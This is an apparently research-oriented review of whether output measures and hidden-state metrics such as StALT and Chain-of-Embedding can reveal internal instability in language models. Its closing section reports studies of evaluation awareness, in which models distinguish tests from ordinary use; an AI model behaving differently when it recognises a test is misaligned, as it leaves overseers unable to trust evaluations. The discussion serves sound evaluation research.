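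The two papers disagree about how much depends on the model. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues consider differences between models minor once accuracy is known. But on MMLU-Pro, worst-tail degradation was 47.3 for Mistral Large 3 and 15.3 for gpt-oss-120b, although their accuracy differed by less than three points. Both papers tested these two models.

Findings also conflict on whether models become more robust as they improve. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of Gemma 4 12B on MMLU, before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Accuracy rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but worst-tail degradation also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7. The scores here are the probabilities the model gave to the correct option. A raw model may spread its probability over several options, leaving the probability of any one option less room to fall, which could explain part of the increase.

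Existing data cannot settle whether models give stable answers to the questions they have mastered. Answers change more often when models are less certain, which supports the February view that mastering a particular question makes a model's answer to it more stable. But Thakur and colleagues found that rewording questions turned 18.5% of models' most confident correct answers wrong, with confidence measured by token probabilities.

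A decisive experiment would run the same models on easy and hard benchmarks, with both the short changes and the long nonsense. It would repeat each question enough times to estimate a success rate in every condition. The random baseline would then use each question's own success rate on the plain prompt instead of a shared rate. The researchers could then look only at questions that a model has mastered. A hundred right answers out of 100 would make a success rate below 97% unlikely, but 20 out of 20 would not be enough, because a model with an 86% success rate manages that about one time in 20.

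If Ashury-Tahan and colleagues are right, models should still correctly answer nearly all of their mastered questions whatever text precedes the question, and should differ little from one another in this respect. If sensitivity is instead largely a property of the model, some models will get many more of their mastered questions wrong than others, even on a benchmark where all of them score 97%.

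## Signs of instability inside a single answer

Researchers have looked for abrupt changes in a model's processing while it writes a single answer. They have used token probabilities, which some companies supply with the text, and hidden states, which are available only to someone who has the model's weights. Repeated runs and altered questions cannot show such changes because they compare one answer with another.

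Most of these studies judge a measure by how well it predicts whether the final answer is right. Benchmarks make that test easy to run, but a measure can predict errors without detecting instability. Answer length, for example, predicts errors quite well.

### A signal from token probabilities

Chen and colleagues designed a score that needs only token probabilities. At each step t, it adds two quantities:

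Iₜ = Dₜ + Hₜ

Hₜ is the entropy of the probabilities for the next token, so it is higher when the model is less certain. Dₜ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the probabilities differ from those at the previous step. If p is the current distribution, q the previous one and m their average, then

D = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / mᵢ)

D is 0 when the distributions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.693, when they have no tokens in common.

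Suppose only two tokens are possible, and their probabilities change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5). The average is (0.7, 0.3). The sum is 0.087 for the current distribution and 0.116 for the previous one, and half their total gives a divergence of 0.102. The current distribution has an entropy of 0.693, and adding the divergence gives a score of about 0.795 for this step.

Chen and colleagues score a whole answer by the highest value of Iₜ at any step, which they call the answer's instability strength. They chose the peak because it captures brief spikes. In most of their runs, they recorded the 50 most likely tokens at each step and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1.

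They first tested the score on 300 questions from GSM8K, with a limit of 128 tokens per answer. AUC here is the probability that a wrong answer has a higher peak than a right one.

| Model | Temperature | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 43.0% | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 12.3% | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3 | 12.3% | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.7 | 9.4% | 0.74 |

These figures are imprecise because Llama got only 37 of the 300 right at temperature 0. The 95% interval for its AUC runs from 0.55 to 0.76. Larger runs gave similar results. On the full GSM8K test of 1,319 questions, the AUC was between 0.64 and 0.71 for six models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. On 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, it was between 0.57 and 0.68.

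A longer answer has more steps at which a high value can occur, so the peak might reflect the answer's length. When Chen and colleagues used only the first 50 steps of each answer, the AUC on the full GSM8K test fell to between 0.57 and 0.65. Length may therefore explain part of the result, but probably not all of it.

Llama got 42% to 43% of the questions right on the full test, more than three times its score in the small runs on the first 300 questions. The paper does not explain the difference. The 128-token limit may have cut off many of Llama's solutions before the final number, although Qwen's accuracy was about the same in both tests. If the limit was the cause, some of the "reasoning failures" in the small runs were unfinished answers. The AUC of 0.67 from the full test is a better guide for Llama.

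### How much of the signal is uncertainty

The score is supposed to detect abrupt change, so the divergence should matter most. An appendix to the paper compares the full score with simpler ones, using Llama's 300 answers at temperature 0:

| Score for each answer | AUC |
|---|---|
| Highest combined score | 0.657 |
| Highest entropy | 0.650 |
| Largest change in entropy between steps | 0.563 |
| Highest divergence | 0.511 |

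Entropy alone does almost as well as the combined score, while divergence alone performs close to chance. The gain of 0.007 from adding divergence is far too small to establish with 300 questions.

In another check, Chen and colleagues shuffled the steps of each answer before calculating the score. The AUC fell only from 0.657 to 0.652. Shuffling destroys the original order of the steps, so a score that measured disruption over time should have done much worse.

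One reason is that the two parts of the score have different ranges. Entropy over 50 tokens can reach ln 50, or 3.9, but the divergence cannot exceed 0.693. A very uncertain step will therefore outweigh even the largest possible divergence.

The divergence also compares probabilities for two different places in the text. After "84 − 15 =" a model may give "69" a probability of 0.97, and at the next step it may give "pencils" the same probability. The two distributions barely overlap, so the divergence is near its maximum even though the solution is going smoothly. Most answers will contain steps like this, which would make the highest divergence nearly the same for all of them. Chen and colleagues found that the highest divergence was nearly constant for Llama. They suggest that recording only 50 tokens caused this, but even the full distributions would often barely overlap.

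Even with just two tokens, the combined score can give the same value to opposite situations:

| Previous step | Current step | Divergence | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| (0.98, 0.02) | (0.02, 0.98) | 0.595 | 0.098 | 0.693 |

Only the bottom row shows an abrupt change, because the model switches almost completely from one token to the other and is confident both times. In the top row, the model is as uncertain as it can be, but nothing changes.

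The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's: a model's uncertainty at its most uncertain step is a moderately good sign that its answer is wrong. In these results, the signal behaves very much like a confidence score, although Chen and colleagues say it is not one.

They also offer a mathematical argument that links the divergence to the hidden state h. If every change in the hidden state alters the scores behind the token probabilities by at least a proportional amount, then

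Dₜ ≥ c · ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖²

The double bars denote the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The inequality means that a large internal change must produce at least some divergence. Someone reading the signal would want to know whether a large divergence requires a large internal change, and the inequality doesn't show that.

A small divergence also doesn't rule out much, because the constant c is usually close to zero in practice. It contains the square of a number no larger than the second-smallest token probability. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that c can shrink towards zero and use the result only as a qualitative guide.

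### Early and late peaks

A high peak does not always precede a wrong answer, so Chen and colleagues also looked at when the peak occurred. In a separate run, Llama-3.2-1B answered 100 GSM8K questions while the program recorded the probability of every token in the model's vocabulary.

| Where the peak occurred | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the answer | 57 | 26 | 46% |
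| Second quarter | 29 | 10 | 35% |
| Second half | 14 | 2 | 14% |

The paper distinguishes two kinds of instability. In corrective instability, the model runs into difficulty, then stabilizes and reaches the right answer. In destructive instability, it does not stabilize and the answer is wrong. The paper treats an early peak in instability as a sign of the corrective kind because enough of the answer remains for the model to recover.

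Only 14 answers had late peaks, and two of them were correct, so the true accuracy after a late peak could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. The evidence that later peaks go with lower accuracy is stronger than the evidence for how much lower. When Chen and colleagues looked for the peak only within the first 50 steps, so that even a late peak left room for recovery, accuracy fell from 54% for the earliest peaks to 28% for the latest.

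The labels "corrective" and "destructive" go beyond this evidence. Every answer has a peak, and the table sorts answers by where the peak falls, regardless of its height. The 57 answers with early peaks may therefore include many that were never unstable. The researchers also did not check whether the model had made an error before the peak and corrected it afterwards.

A simpler explanation is that uncertainty matters more at some points than at others. At the start of a reply, "Mara", "First" and "To find" may be equally likely, so entropy is high even though all three can lead to the same solution. Near the end, when the model is writing the answer itself, a peak in entropy may mean that it gives 69 and 71 similar probabilities, and picking the wrong one makes the answer wrong.

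Chen and colleagues looked for other differences at the peak in 900 answers from the 300-question runs. They measured the gap in log probability between the two most likely tokens. At the peak this gap shrank by 1.82 in correct answers and by 1.05 in wrong ones, and they interpret the larger drop as decisive revision. They also measured how much the ten most likely tokens changed from the previous step, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a completely new set). The average was 0.82 in correct answers and 0.84 in wrong ones, too small a difference to distinguish orderly revision from chaos. Both values are high, as expected if successive steps usually concern different words.

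On ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, the relation reversed. The AUC was 0.054, so right answers nearly always had higher peaks than wrong ones. But Llama got only eight of the 300 questions right (2.7%), far below what guessing would give. Many of its replies were probably in a form that the grading program could not match to the reference answer.

Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to "stable-but-wrong" errors, in which the model goes wrong without any spike in the signal. Eight right answers are little evidence of how the signal works on logic questions in general. But stable-but-wrong errors also occurred on GSM8K, and no measure of uncertainty can reveal an error that the model makes confidently.

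### Movement in the hidden states

Hidden states offer more direct evidence about internal processing. Furuya and Tanimura measure two distances for each token t and layer l:

aₜˡ = ‖hₜˡ − hₜ₋₁ˡ‖  and  bₜˡ = ‖hₜˡ − hₜˡ⁻¹‖

The distance a is how far the hidden state in one layer moves from one token to the next. The distance b is how far the hidden state for one token moves from one layer to the next. Their measure, Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition (StALT), averages a over the answer and gives more weight to layers where b is large:

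wₜˡ = exp(bₜˡ) / Σₖ exp(bₜᵏ)

StALT = (1 / (T − 1)) Σₜ Σₗ wₜˡ aₜˡ

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and the sum over t starts at the second token. Suppose a model has two layers, and at one token the values of a are 3 and 10 while the values of b are 1 and 2. The weights are 0.27 and 0.73, so this token contributes 0.27 × 3 + 0.73 × 10, or about 8.1. An unweighted average would give 6.5.

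In real models, the weights seem to be much more lopsided. Furuya and Tanimura tried a version that gives all the weight to the layer with the largest b. For Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, this version had an AUC of 0.777, the same as the standard formula. Weighting all layers equally lowered the AUC to 0.725. For this model, StALT amounts to the average distance moved in whichever layer changes each token's state the most.

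The study tested five reasoning models and two non-reasoning models, running each benchmark five times at a temperature of 0.7. In the reasoning models, right answers generally had higher StALT than wrong ones. The gap was largest in mathematics and the STEM subjects of MMLU-Pro, and smaller in subjects that depend more on knowledge, such as history and law. In the non-reasoning models, the gap was small or inconsistent.

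The next table compares StALT with two simpler predictors, a short answer and low average entropy. AUC now means the probability that a measure ranks a right answer above a wrong one. The figures are averages of the published results for three Qwen3 models and for the other two reasoning models, SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b.

| Benchmark | Qwen3: StALT | Qwen3: length | Qwen3: entropy | Other two: StALT | Other two: length | Other two: entropy |
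|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| MMLU-Pro, STEM | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

StALT usually predicts better than entropy, but it has little or no advantage over token count. For the Qwen3 models, where Furuya and Tanimura first noticed the pattern, StALT predicts slightly better than token count on most benchmarks. For the other two models, token count is the better predictor on all five benchmarks.

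StALT can still provide information that length does not. Furuya and Tanimura grouped Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 answers by length and found that StALT separated right from wrong answers within the groups. They report this check for only one model on one benchmark, so it doesn't show how often StALT adds information beyond length.

For the Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a change of direction between successive hidden states seems to predict success just as well as the distance moved. The StALT paper argues that distance matters more, because a version of its score that uses the angle between the states fell below chance. But that version measures similarity, which is high when the direction changes little. Its AUC for these models was between 0.16 and 0.19, and reversing the score gives 0.81 to 0.84, as good as StALT itself.

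### Changing how much the model has to work out

To find out what StALT measures, Furuya and Tanimura first compared the base Qwen3-4B model, the finished model with thinking mode off, and the finished model with thinking mode on, using 472 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. StALT and accuracy both rose from each condition to the next.

They then gave the model part or all of a worked solution in the prompt. As they supplied more of the solution, accuracy rose, but StALT fell among both right and wrong answers. The overall average does not fully show this fall, because right answers have higher StALT and made up a growing share of the total. With a full solution in the prompt, the average therefore returned almost to its starting level.

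In a third experiment, Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned the model on solutions to the problems it would be tested on. Accuracy improved slightly while StALT fell steadily. They suggest that the model came to rely more on memorised patterns and less on working things out internally.

These results fit the view that StALT reflects how much reasoning the model does internally, but other explanations remain. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which can change the size of the numbers in its hidden states without changing how it reasons. The prompts with worked solutions avoid this problem because the weights stay the same, but text that follows a worked example may produce different hidden states simply because it is easier to predict.

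Another result breaks the pattern, because StALT on GPQA Diamond was highest with thinking mode off. Turning it on raised accuracy substantially and nearly tripled output length, but StALT fell back to the base model's level. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that the longer answers included more recall of facts, which lowered the average. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and did not test it separately.

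In the experiments, models showed less internal movement and scored higher when the prompt contained the solution. A high score with little internal movement therefore need not mean that anything is wrong.

### Other measures from hidden states

StALT is one of several attempts to use hidden states to predict whether an answer is right. In *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) follow the hidden state from layer to layer instead of from token to token. They average the hidden states of all the tokens at each layer to get one list of numbers per layer. They measure the distance and the angle between each layer's list and the next, relative to the total change from the first layer to the last.

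Right answers tended to have larger distances and smaller angles, and Chain-of-Embedding combines the two into one score. The table shows the score's average AUC for seven models with 7 to 72 billion weights, alongside that of the best competing measure that did not use hidden states.

| Type of question | Chain-of-Embedding | Best measure from text or token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.75 | 0.66 (entropy) |
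| Reasoning | 0.64 | 0.55 (entropy) |
| Knowledge | 0.64 | 0.56 (agreement across altered prompts) |
| Reading comprehension | 0.65 | 0.59 (agreement across altered prompts) |

All seven were ordinary instruction-following models, and the method gave very different results on reasoning models. When Furuya and Tanimura applied it to MATH-500, its AUC was 0.72 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B, both non-reasoning models. For the three Qwen3 reasoning models, it was 0.40, 0.44 and 0.29. An AUC of 0.29 is a fairly strong relation in the wrong direction. The same internal pattern goes with right answers in some models and wrong answers in others, so someone using the measure on a new model would have to find out which applies.

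Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, studied three reasoning models, each with about 14 billion weights. The models answered each question five times on GPQA Diamond, the AIME competition of 2025 and a set of problems about finding the shortest route. The researchers divided each chain of thought into segments of 500 tokens and averaged the hidden states within each segment. They then calculated three measures in each layer and averaged them over the layers:

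- Net change is the distance between the first segment and the last, divided by the number of segments.
- Cumulative change is the sum of the distances between successive segments.
- Aligned change is the average cosine between each move and the overall direction from start to finish. It is 1 when every move goes in that direction and negative when the moves mostly go against it.

If a hidden state had only one number, it might go from 0 to 2, 4 and 6 over four segments in one chain of thought. In another, it might go from 0 to 5, down to 1 and then to 2.

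| Path | Net change | Cumulative change | Aligned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6 | 6 / 4 = 1.5 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1 |
| 0, 5, 1, 2 | 2 / 4 = 0.5 | 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 | (1 − 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.33 |

The second path is longer but ends closer to where it started. Vilas and colleagues found that right answers tended to have more net and aligned change and less cumulative change, like the first path. The average AUC was 0.71 for net change, 0.73 for aligned change and 0.74 for cumulative change with its sign reversed. Measures based on token probabilities did worse, at 0.59 for the gap between the top two tokens, 0.49 for perplexity and 0.44 for entropy.

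Those competing measures were weak because they used the probabilities of a single token, which the model produced when prompted for its final answer after reasoning. Furuya and Tanimura got better results by averaging entropy over the whole response. The main comparison by Vilas and colleagues also leaves out answer length. Cumulative change adds up more distances in a longer chain of thought, and net change divides by the number of segments, so both would tend to favour short answers even if the hidden states held no further information.

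Right answers have higher StALT but less cumulative change. Both can be true because StALT is an average per token, while cumulative change is a total. For example, a right answer of 1,000 tokens that moves 10 units per token covers 10,000 units, while a wrong answer of 3,000 tokens that moves 8 units per token covers 24,000. The two measures also work on different scales, because averaging over 500 tokens removes most of the movement between neighbouring tokens.

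### What a prediction may rest on

*Knowing Before Saying* (2025) reports that, before a model finishes a chain of thought, its hidden states already encode information about whether the chain will succeed. Furuya and Tanimura also found an early signal when they calculated StALT from only the first quarter of each answer. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.74 for the whole answer.

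Early prediction would be useful for stopping a failing answer, but these measures may only be detecting that a question is hard. Hard questions may produce distinctive hidden states from the start, and the model is more likely to get them wrong. A measure could therefore predict errors without detecting anything about how the reasoning went.

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would remove this problem, since the difficulty is the same for both. The reported AUCs mix answers to different questions. Chen and colleagues' runs at temperature 0 contain only one answer per question, so they can't be used to compare answers to the same question.

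There is some evidence that hidden states carry information about more than a question's difficulty. Vilas and colleagues also used their hidden-state measures to choose among several answers to the same question. This raised accuracy by 2.6% on average compared with a majority vote, while using up to 70% fewer tokens. The question's difficulty is the same for every answer, so it cannot explain the better choices, though the length of the answers still might.

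### Why movement, uncertainty and instability differ

Papers on this subject often describe their measures in similar terms. Wang and colleagues, for instance, describe the larger angles in wrong answers as a more "unstable" path through the layers, and the larger distances in right answers as a more "convoluted" one. Three quantities can vary independently here, so it helps to separate them.

| Quantity | What it describes | Example from Mara's question |
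|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | How widely the model spreads probability over the next token | The reply could begin with "Mara" or "First". |
| Movement | How far the hidden states travel | They shift as the model goes from "7 boxes" to "× 12" to "= 84". |
| Internal instability | Abrupt or erratic change in the processing | Partway through the multiplication, the processing switches to a different calculation. |

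A model can be uncertain without any abrupt change, as when two tokens each stay at a probability of 0.5. Its hidden states can also change a lot, but steadily. A difficult problem may require many intermediate results, and the hidden states have to change to represent them. That may be why large changes in hidden states tend to accompany right answers in reasoning models.

Averages are a poor way to find abrupt change. A hidden state that moves 2 units at each of four steps has the same average movement as one that stays still for three steps and then jumps 8 units. StALT averages over the whole answer, Chain-of-Embedding averages over all the tokens before measuring anything, and Vilas and colleagues average over 500 tokens at a time. A sharp shift at one token could disappear in any of these averages. Chen and colleagues look for a peak instead, but the peak they find mostly reflects uncertainty.

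Hidden states probably change sharply whenever a model finishes a sentence or switches from words to numbers. To tell whether a jump is abnormal, researchers would need to know how much the same model's hidden states usually change at similar points in other answers. None of these studies provides this baseline, so their results do not establish how often a model reaches a right answer through unstable processing.

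### Repair and breakdown

Even an abnormal abrupt change could improve or harm the answer, and its size alone would not show which. Suppose a model writes "7 × 12 = 82", then "wait, that should be 84", and goes on to answer 69. Its token probabilities and hidden states might both shift sharply at "wait", and the shift corrects the solution. Now suppose it correctly writes "7 × 12 = 84" and then starts to add the 15 pencils instead of subtracting them. That shift might be just as large, but it makes the answer wrong.

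Reasoning models probably correct their own mistakes often. In tests by Shojaee and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually tried wrong solutions first on moderately difficult puzzles, and a model that never changed course would have failed them. Training a model to keep its internal signals smooth could therefore make it less able to correct itself.

The timing of a change is only indirect evidence of whether it was a repair or a breakdown. A more direct test would be to stop the model just before and just after a sharp change and have it answer immediately each time. The change was probably a repair if the answer goes from wrong to right, and a breakdown if it goes from right to wrong. If the answer stays the same, the change may have affected only the wording. Repeating the test at randomly chosen points in the same chains of thought would show how often the answer changes anyway. An immediate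 answer may be wrong only because the model had not finished its working, so the test would suit problems where the model has already reached a candidate answer.

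## Whether output measures can capture internal stability

The argument that output measures can't reveal unstable processing combines four claims of very different strength.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One accuracy figure does not reveal internal instability. | True. |
| Averages over many runs do not reveal it either. | True of averages, although disagreement between runs may be weak evidence. |
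| No finite set of output tests can rule it out. | True, but tests can make it less likely. |
| Outputs carry no information about it. | False. |

An accuracy figure counts only final answers, so it treats a steady calculation and an erratic one alike if both reach 69.

More runs make the average accuracy more precise but don't show how the model processes the question. Suppose two models each answer Mara's question correctly in 900 of 1,000 runs. One works evenly but sometimes makes arithmetic errors. The other switches abruptly between calculations in half of its runs and usually recovers. If instability makes a model fail more often, its average will fall, but weak arithmetic would also lower it.

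The last two claims cover every possible output measure, so judging them requires an account of how outputs depend on hidden states.

### How far an output limits the internal change behind it

Chen and colleagues write the token probabilities as a function of the hidden state, p = g(h). Such a function has bounded gain if there is a number L such that, for any two hidden states h and h′,

‖g(h) − g(h′)‖ ≤ L · ‖h − h′‖

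If a model's output changes by at most L times the change in its hidden state, then an output change of size d requires a hidden-state change of at least d / L. For example, if L is 4 and the output moves by 2, the hidden state must have moved by at least 0.5.

The inequality sets no upper limit on the internal change. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, u and v, and the output is 4u. If only v changes, from 0 to 1,000, the output stays the same. A small output change would imply a small internal change only if the output always changed by at least m · ‖h − h′‖, for some m above zero. The internal change would then lie between d / L and d / m. Chen and colleagues give a bound of this kind for their own signal, but it is usually too weak to help.

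The inequality applies to token probabilities, not to text. Suppose "69" and "71" are the only candidates and the temperature is 0. If the probability of "69" falls from 0.501 to 0.499, the answer changes to "71", although the hidden state may barely have changed. If it falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the answer is still "69". Whether the answer changes therefore doesn't establish how large the internal change was.

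Someone with all of a model's token probabilities and the weights of its final step can usually work out the last layer's hidden state, apart from its overall size, because a vocabulary usually has many more tokens than a hidden state has numbers. But companies that supply probabilities tend to give only those of the most likely tokens, and the last layer is only one of dozens.

### A component that nobody reads out

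Control theory, the study of how to regulate machines and other changing systems, has a term for this problem. A system is observable if someone who watches its outputs for long enough can work out its internal state. The following system is not. It has two components, a and b, which both start at 1, and its output y is a alone:

aₜ₊₁ = 0.5aₜ,  bₜ₊₁ = 1.2bₜ,  yₜ = aₜ

The output halves at every step and seems to settle at zero. Meanwhile, b grows by a fifth at every step and is about 38 times its starting value after 20 steps. If someone then changes the readout to a + b, the output jumps from about 0.000001 to 38. Before that change, the outputs would have been identical if b had started at 0, so no one could have told the two cases apart from the outputs.

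Even a slight link between the components makes the system observable. Suppose a also picks up a thousandth of b at each step, so that aₜ₊₁ = 0.5aₜ + 0.001bₜ. Two successive outputs are then enough to calculate b:

bₜ = (yₜ₊₁ − 0.5yₜ) / 0.001

| Step | Value of b | Output without the link | Output with the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.0010 | 0.0098 |
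| 20 | 38.3 | 0.000001 | 0.055 |

An observer with perfect instruments could find b after one step, but an observer who can detect only differences of 0.01 or more would notice nothing unusual until about step 11. So whether outputs reveal a hidden component can depend on how strongly the component affects them and how precisely the observer measures them.

Control engineers call b unstable because it grows without limit, not because it changes abruptly. The example is relevant only to whether outputs can reveal what happens inside a system.

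### Why a language model differs from the example

The starting value of component b cannot be inferred from the outputs. A language model has no such starting value because its weights and the complete text determine its hidden states, apart from rounding.

Anyone who has a model's weights can use its text to find an abrupt internal change, so outputs carry some information about internal stability. But a measure that needs the weights is not an output-level metric. Someone who has only the text cannot find the change, and some companies hide the chain of thought, which leaves the text incomplete.

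The reply also applies to only one model at a time. Two models with different weights can produce the same text from different hidden states, just as two systems with different values of b can give the same outputs.

A model may also hold information that the current question does not require. Suppose a longer version of Mara's question describes her buying and selling erasers, and the model's internal count of the erasers becomes less accurate with every sale. The question asks only about pencils, so the answer is still 69. A follow-up question about the erasers would expose the error, much as a change of readout would. An evaluator can often expose a hidden problem this way, but only by thinking of the right question.

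### The same answers from different processes

Philosophers have long argued about whether behaviour can show what kind of process produced it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing behind it. He argues against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever someone types.

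Block imagines a machine that can hold any typed conversation of up to an hour. Only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour, so a large team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one party's replies make sense. At each turn, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin like the current one, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it.

Block describes a machine that can reply sensibly to anything. He thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but they are not evidence that the person copying the moves is a brilliant player.

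Block argues only that at least one kind of processing, looking up prepared replies, is not intelligent whatever behaviour it produces. His argument does not require an intelligent system to work like a human. Martians who behaved like us could be intelligent even if they processed information very differently.

*Behaviorism and psychologism: Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound*, a later journal article, argues that the machine in Block's example lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, the example does not establish that the processes matter.

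The size of the list is a more practical problem. If the person typing had only 1,000 choices for each of 40 remarks, the list would need 10¹²⁰ branches, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle, which may be enough for a claim about what intelligence is. But an evaluator can rule out a complete list in a real model, which is far too small to hold one. Wide success on new questions is then evidence that the model uses a more general method, although that method may still include many shortcuts.

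Block's argument is about intelligence and applies only partly to stability. His machine replies by looking up sentences, which is a perfectly regular process, so it would pass any test for abrupt internal change. The example supports the view that different processes can produce the same behaviour, but it gives no reason to think any of them is unstable.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

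*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that have practically the same outputs but very different internals. Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Each network is made of small units called neurons, and plotting one neuron's value at every pixel produces a picture of what that neuron contributes.

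The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from sets of 15, with no fixed goal. One line of breeding produced a picture of a skull. The researchers then gave a network of the same design random weights and trained it to copy the skull using stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in many small steps to reduce the error. The copy looked the same as the original.

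In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Different neurons handle the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. The trained copy has irregular, patchy patterns whose left and right sides do not match until the output layer.

The researchers also changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing some single weights opens the skull's mouth or makes it wink while leaving it recognisable. In the trained copy, every such change distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

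Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one idea, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. They checked that the difference did not come from how they displayed the neurons, and found the same disorder in networks built from a more common type of neuron.

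This evidence is stronger than any benchmark in one respect, because the picture shows the output for every possible pixel. Even a complete test of the outputs could not have revealed how differently the two networks work. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such cases in causal terms, as pairs of representations that are equivalent in everything an observer sees but differ once someone intervenes.

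### Whether language models are fractured too

Much of Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models comes from outputs. When asked to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, GPT-3 answered 9 in all three attempts. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. The researchers infer that it used different procedures for office supplies and animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake.

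In April 2025, GPT-4o was asked to replace the first, third, fifth and seventh items in a sequence. It succeeded all three times with numbers and failed all three times with the words of a sentence. It may have failed because it favoured correct grammar, which is a simpler explanation than a fractured procedure. The sentence began "I am", and replacing "I" with "You" gives "You am" unless the model also changes "am", which the instructions did not allow. Three attempts at each task are also very few.

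The GPT-3 example supports the reply that varied inputs can expose what one test misses. Someone who asked only about pencils would have missed the fault, but could have found it by also asking about chickens, without looking inside the model.

GPT-4's success is harder to interpret because the model may have learned one general procedure for adding things up or kept several separate procedures that now cover more cases. Kumar and colleagues say its correct answers are not enough to tell which. They expect any remaining fractures to matter most where training data is scarce, such as at the frontiers of research.

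One study of Claude's internal workings found that it added 36 and 59 partly by estimating the rough size of the total. This isn't necessarily a defect, since people also combine rough estimates with exact methods.

The skull networks are only an analogy for language models, which have a different design and learn from far more varied data. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data, or design features that modern models already have, might reduce the problem. Fracture is also a lasting property of a network's weights, while internal instability occurs while a model is producing an answer. The trained copy performs the same calculation every time it draws a given pixel, so its disorder is not evidence of erratic processing.

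### What passing many tests can establish

A model can pass any number of tests and still have a fault that the next input exposes. Tests on bridges and medicines have the same limit, so it is not a special weakness of output measures. Test results can still show that a fault is much less likely.

If a model fails a fraction q of questions of some kind, its chance of passing n chosen at random is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1% and n = 300, that chance is about 5%, so 300 successes in a row are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This evidence covers only questions of that kind and failures that change the answer.

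Output tests provide evidence about internal stability as long as models with stable and unstable processing change their answers at different rates. Suppose unstable models change their answers after 30% of harmless rewordings and stable models after 10%. One changed answer then triples the odds that a model is unstable, while ten independent rewordings without a change multiply those odds by (0.7 / 0.9)¹⁰, or about 0.08. The odds never reach zero, so the tests cannot rule out instability.

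These rates are invented, and nobody can replace them with real ones until there is an accepted way to sort models into stable and unstable. Without real rates, researchers cannot tell whether an answer that changes when nonsense precedes the question comes from unstable processing or from a model that was already undecided between two answers.

The two rates would be equal if instability had no effect on any answer. Instability doesn't matter to someone who uses only the answers if it has no effect on the answer to any input they will ever give the model. Tests cover only some of those inputs, so finding no effect in tests supports a much weaker claim than that instability will never affect an answer.

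Other people have reasons to care about a model's internals even if its answers don't change. Developers often adjust a model's weights after testing it, and the two skull networks produced matching pictures but responded very differently when their weights were changed. A claim that a model's reasoning process is stable can also be false even if every answer is right, because the claim is about the process.

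### Models that recognise a test

A set of tests is a good guide to ordinary use only if the model behaves similarly in both. Language models can often tell the two apart, an ability called evaluation awareness. This ability can make even a very large set of tests unrepresentative, though it is not a form of instability.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from ordinary use. It used 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. A model read each record and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the conversation served a real need or was meant to assess the model in it. The score for each record was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

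Twelve models distinguished tests from ordinary use with AUCs ranging from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

The measurement has its own biases. Models from all three companies rated ordinary conversations written by Claude models as more natural, and in one experiment the identity of the model that wrote the records accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores. Short questions were also more common in the test records, and programming sessions in the ordinary ones, so the models may partly have been recognising the type of task.

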